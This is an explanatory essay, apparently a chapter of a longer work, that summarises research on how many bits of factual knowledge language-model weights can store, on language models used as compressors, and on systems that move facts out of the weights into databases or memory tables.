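Researchers can measure how much a whole network holds without knowing which neurons or experts hold a fact. They can train it on invented facts that amount to a known number of bits, then calculate how many of those bits it learned. They can also move facts into a separate store and test what the network can still do without the store.

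### Counting bits in invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so one person's facts did not help predict another's. Together with a choice of pronoun, these facts amount to 47.6 bits per person.

A model's loss on the names and facts shows how much it has learned:

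bits learned = N × [(log2 N₀ − name loss) + (47.6 − fact loss)]

N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and both losses are in bits per person. The formula leaves out the loss on phrases such as "spent her early years in", because they aren't facts about anyone.

Suppose a model has learned a million biographies perfectly, so its fact loss is zero. Its name loss is still log2 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits, because it can't predict whose biography comes next. A model that hadn't learned which names exist would need 27.3 bits per name. The trained model has learned the difference, about 7.3 bits, plus 47.6 bits of facts for each person. That makes 54.9 bits per person, or 54.9 million bits in total.

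Allen-Zhu and Li divided such totals by the number of parameters (individual weights). Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits per parameter, and never more than 2.3, if they trained on each fact 1,000 times. They reached about 1 bit if they trained on it 100 times. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 after training made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the figure to 0.7.

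Models with no feed-forward layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can store facts too, even if feed-forward layers store most of them in ordinary models. Removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy much more than that layer's share of the facts, which suggests that many facts depend on several layers at once.

To check that a model could use what it had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li trained it further on questions about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. It could use most of the facts if they were worded in many different ways in the original biographies. If each biography always had the same wording, the model stored nearly as many bits but could answer almost none of the questions, so you can't tell from a bit count whether a model has knowledge about a person or has only memorised a paragraph.

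### Memorising random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to separate memorisation from generalisation. A model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" may have memorised the answer or calculated it. To tell how much a model has memorised, they compare it with a reference model that represents what anyone could learn from text of the same kind:

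memorised bits = bits to encode the text with the reference model − bits to encode it with both models available

The method encodes each text with whichever of the two models gives it the higher probability. If the reference model predicts a text just as well, the other model's success doesn't count as memorisation.

Morris and colleagues first used random strings, which contain nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added strings to the training data, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. The average across models was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, and their overall estimate for GPT-style models is 3.6.

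They then trained models on web pages. With small training sets, the models memorised much of the text. Their predictions of new text began to improve only when the training set contained more bits than the model could hold. One explanation is that a full model has to share information between texts. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a model for using its weights, but a limited number of weights may act like such a penalty.

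Large models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token.

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 differ partly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and facts, although the weights must also store sentence patterns and link each name to several facts. Morris and colleagues count every token in their random strings. The amount of training also differed. A million training steps with 2,048 strings each would show a model each of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more training would have raised their figure, and neither experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of what is counted.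 Morris and colleagues attribute the lower figure to quantization (rounding the weights), but Allen-Zhu and Li measured it before rounding any weights.

### A model and an encyclopedia

English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in February 2024. At roughly six bytes per word, including spaces, that is 27 gigabytes of plain text, or 216 billion bits. The table compares this with a model of 7 billion parameters.

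| | At 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 14 billion bits | 25 billion bits |
| Size as a file | 1.75 GB | 3.15 GB |
| Share of the model's own 16-bit weights | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of Wikipedia's plain text | 6.5% | 11.7% |

Neither capacity is close to the size of the plain text, but the facts in an encyclopedia take fewer bits than its sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word if their estimate of 20.5 billion words is right. This is a guess, and it depends on which facts count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a structured database, in 100 passes.

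A real model probably holds fewer encyclopedic facts than its capacity allows, since much of its training text is about other things. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of one part useful biographies and seven parts biographies of people who hardly ever reappeared. After 100 exposures, the models had learned about 20 times less from the useful biographies than models trained without the others. Marking the useful biographies with a special token reduced this loss to a factor of two. A web address at the top of a page might have a similar effect.

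### Language models as compressors

A model's predictions can also compress text directly, by a method called arithmetic coding. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual token, then repeats this within that part for each later token. The final interval's width equals the model's probability for the whole text, so specifying a number inside it takes about −log2(probability) bits. Anyone with that number and the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text.

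Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, using one gigabyte of Wikipedia from 2006, including the markup. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Gzip and LZMA2 are ordinary compression programs.

| Compressor | Weights not counted | Weights counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
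| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla encodes the text in the fewest bits, but its weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that nobody can recover the text without the model, so strictly the weights should count. Counting them gives a two-part code, made up of the weights and the compressed text, and the small transformer's is the shortest.

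The size of the weights matters less when there is more text to compress. If the percentages stayed the same, Llama 2 would beat LZMA2 on more than about 100 gigabytes of text, and Chinchilla on more than about 950. Wikipedia's 27 gigabytes of plain text would not be enough for either. But these figures count two bytes per weight, which is probably too many, since one byte per weight preserved almost all the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

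A model can compress data well without relying on stored facts about the world. Chinchilla was trained on text that included Wikipedia, so its training data may have included some of the test articles. But it also reduced small pieces of photographs to 48.0% of their size, compared with 58.5% for a program designed for images, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for one designed for sound. It was trained mostly on text, so it must have picked up most of the patterns from the part of the picture or recording it had already processed.

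### Moving facts into a database

If a model's facts are in its weights, removing them should make the model worse at recalling them but leave its other abilities mostly intact. Many systems that retrieve documents don't test this. RETRO, for example, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, finds passages similar to the current text and feeds them to the network through extra attention layers. According to *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), retrieval during training can reduce memorisation, but most such systems leave the knowledge in the weights largely intact. Their document stores therefore duplicate many facts that the weights still hold.

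Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. A language model extracted 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, each with an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. It also inserted a database query into the text wherever one of these facts appeared. The researchers then trained new models on this text but excluded the values returned by the database from the loss. Training therefore rewarded a model for querying the database for Napoleon's birth date and copying the answer, rather than memorising it.

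Feldman and colleagues' later system looks up text with an activation vector instead of a written query. When the network produces a special token, a program takes the activation vector at that position, finds the closest vector in an index and inserts the text stored with it. Training brings the vector close to the one the network produces for a question with the same answer. The index built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and each entry can be any short piece of text.

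Both teams compared their models with ordinary ones trained on the same source text, then switched off the database. T-REx consists of factual statements for a model to complete, PopQA of questions about less well-known people and things, and SimpleQA of difficult factual questions. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports.

| | Ordinary model | Model with database | Database switched off |
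|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues, FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Feldman and colleagues, PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |

The best evidence that facts moved out of the weights comes from T-REx. Without their databases, both models did much worse on this test than ordinary models of the same size, which had to store the facts in their weights. On SimpleQA, the ordinary model stored hardly any of the facts, so the database mostly added knowledge. On FactScore, Feldman and colleagues' model beat the ordinary one even without its database. It probably didn't store more facts, since a model can raise this score by making safer claims.

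Switching off the database may also disrupt a model that has learned to depend on it, so missing facts may not explain the whole drop. Zhao and colleagues have some separate evidence that the weights lack the facts, because their model's loss on the masked values stayed high during training on invented authors. When they deleted some of these authors' entries from the database, the model behaved as if it had never had them and its other abilities didn't suffer, a result that edits to a network's weights have rarely achieved.

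Offloading the facts did little harm to general language ability, since both kinds of model did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests of language understanding. But the largest had fewer than 400 million parameters, and larger models might behave differently. Zhao and colleagues' database holds only facts that fit its three-part format, and they acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. The 38.5% on T-REx probably reflects this remaining knowledge, along with good guesses.

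### Memories made of weights

Some newer systems keep the memory as trained weights but separate it from the main network. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) describe one developed at Apple. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 broad topics, divided each topic into 16 narrower ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536 topics at the lowest level. Topics have their own blocks of weights, which the system adds to the feed-forward layers when it processes text about them. A block for a narrow topic changes only when the network trains on similar documents, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite what the block holds.

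The memory helped most with rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for 17% of the least-mentioned chemical elements, but adding about 10% more parameters from the memory raised this to 83%. In many of the experiments, however, the researchers had already trained the main network and kept it fixed, so the memory could add facts but not remove any from that network.

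DeepSeek's Engram (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026) uses the last few tokens to look up rows in a large table. One version had 55 experts instead of 72, and the 5.7 billion parameters this saved went into the table, so the total stayed at 26.7 billion. Trained with the same amount of computation, this version did substantially better on long-text tests than the one without a table. This shows that a table can replace some of the experts, but it doesn't show which facts moved into the table.

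Developers now use this design in much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters in Engram tables, which the system can keep outside the main processors' memory and fetch as needed. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes similar tables in a model from Alibaba.

A program calculates each address in an Engram table from the tokens alone, without a search, as *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) explains. "In Dover" therefore leads to the same rows whether the text is about the English port or the capital of Delaware. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the network compares what it retrieves with its current activations and suppresses material that doesn't fit. It can suppress information about the wrong Dover, but it can't use the context to fetch a different row. Conversely, "Calais" and "the French port opposite Dover" lead to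 different rows, although they refer to the same place. The table stores information about sequences of tokens, and the rest of the network has to connect it to whatever the passage is about.

### What a lookup needs

A database can hold the fact that Calais is in France, but the text about Anna doesn't contain a database query. To look up which country she woke up in, Zhao and colleagues' model would have to infer that she woke up where she slept, that this was Calais, and that the relevant relation is "country". If a later sentence called the town "the port", the model would still have to query the database for Calais. Feldman and colleagues' model doesn't have to write the name, but its activations must still select the right entry.

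Retrieving the right entry seems to be harder than using it. Feldman and colleagues examined the wrong answers on PopQA from a version of the model trained on more web text. Most came from retrieving the wrong entry and fewer from not looking anything up, while the model rarely misused a correct fact. Forcing a lookup before each answer improved scores on some tests by up to 9.3 points.

Like the key in the birthplace example, the address is short, and 26 bits are enough to pick one of 54.6 million facts. But something has to turn each passage into the right address, because many sentences can require the same entry, and one name can require different entries depending on the sentence.

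That ability doesn't have to be in the main network. In Apple's system, a separate trained network identifies the topic, which determines which blocks to fetch. A table of nicknames could also help by linking "the Big Apple" to New York, but the system would then have to recognise when "the big apple" is a piece of fruit. Another table could list clues for that, but something would have to choose among the clues. This is Hofstadter's regress again, and in these systems it ends in a trained network that runs without looking up further rules.

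Facts about entities are therefore easier to move out of the weights than the ability to identify what a passage is about, but the two overlap. To identify "Jordan scored 40 points" as being about a basketball player and not a country, a model needs some knowledge of basketball and countries. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that people are born to a mother at some place and time, and move out details such as Napoleon's date of birth. Without any general knowledge, the model might lack the information that there was a date to look up.

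### The edge of the interpreter

Whether "interpreter" should mean the weights or the whole system depends on the question. The description-length argument is about the whole system, since it holds whichever part supplies the missing bits. But explaining what connects "Calais" and "the French port opposite Dover" requires looking at the part that identifies the town, and a database of facts may have no role in identifying it.

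The weights aren't a clear boundary either. Engram's tables and Apple's memory blocks are weights, even when they are stored separately from the main network. They were trained to work with that network and would be useless to most others, so it makes sense to count them as part of the interpreter.

A text database is different, because any reader of English could use the entry "Calais, country, France". The network has to interpret the signs in that entry like the rest of its input, so in this respect the entry is more like an addition to the message. Feldman and colleagues' index combines the two, storing each entry as ordinary text under a vector that their network produced, so another network would need its own index to find the same text.
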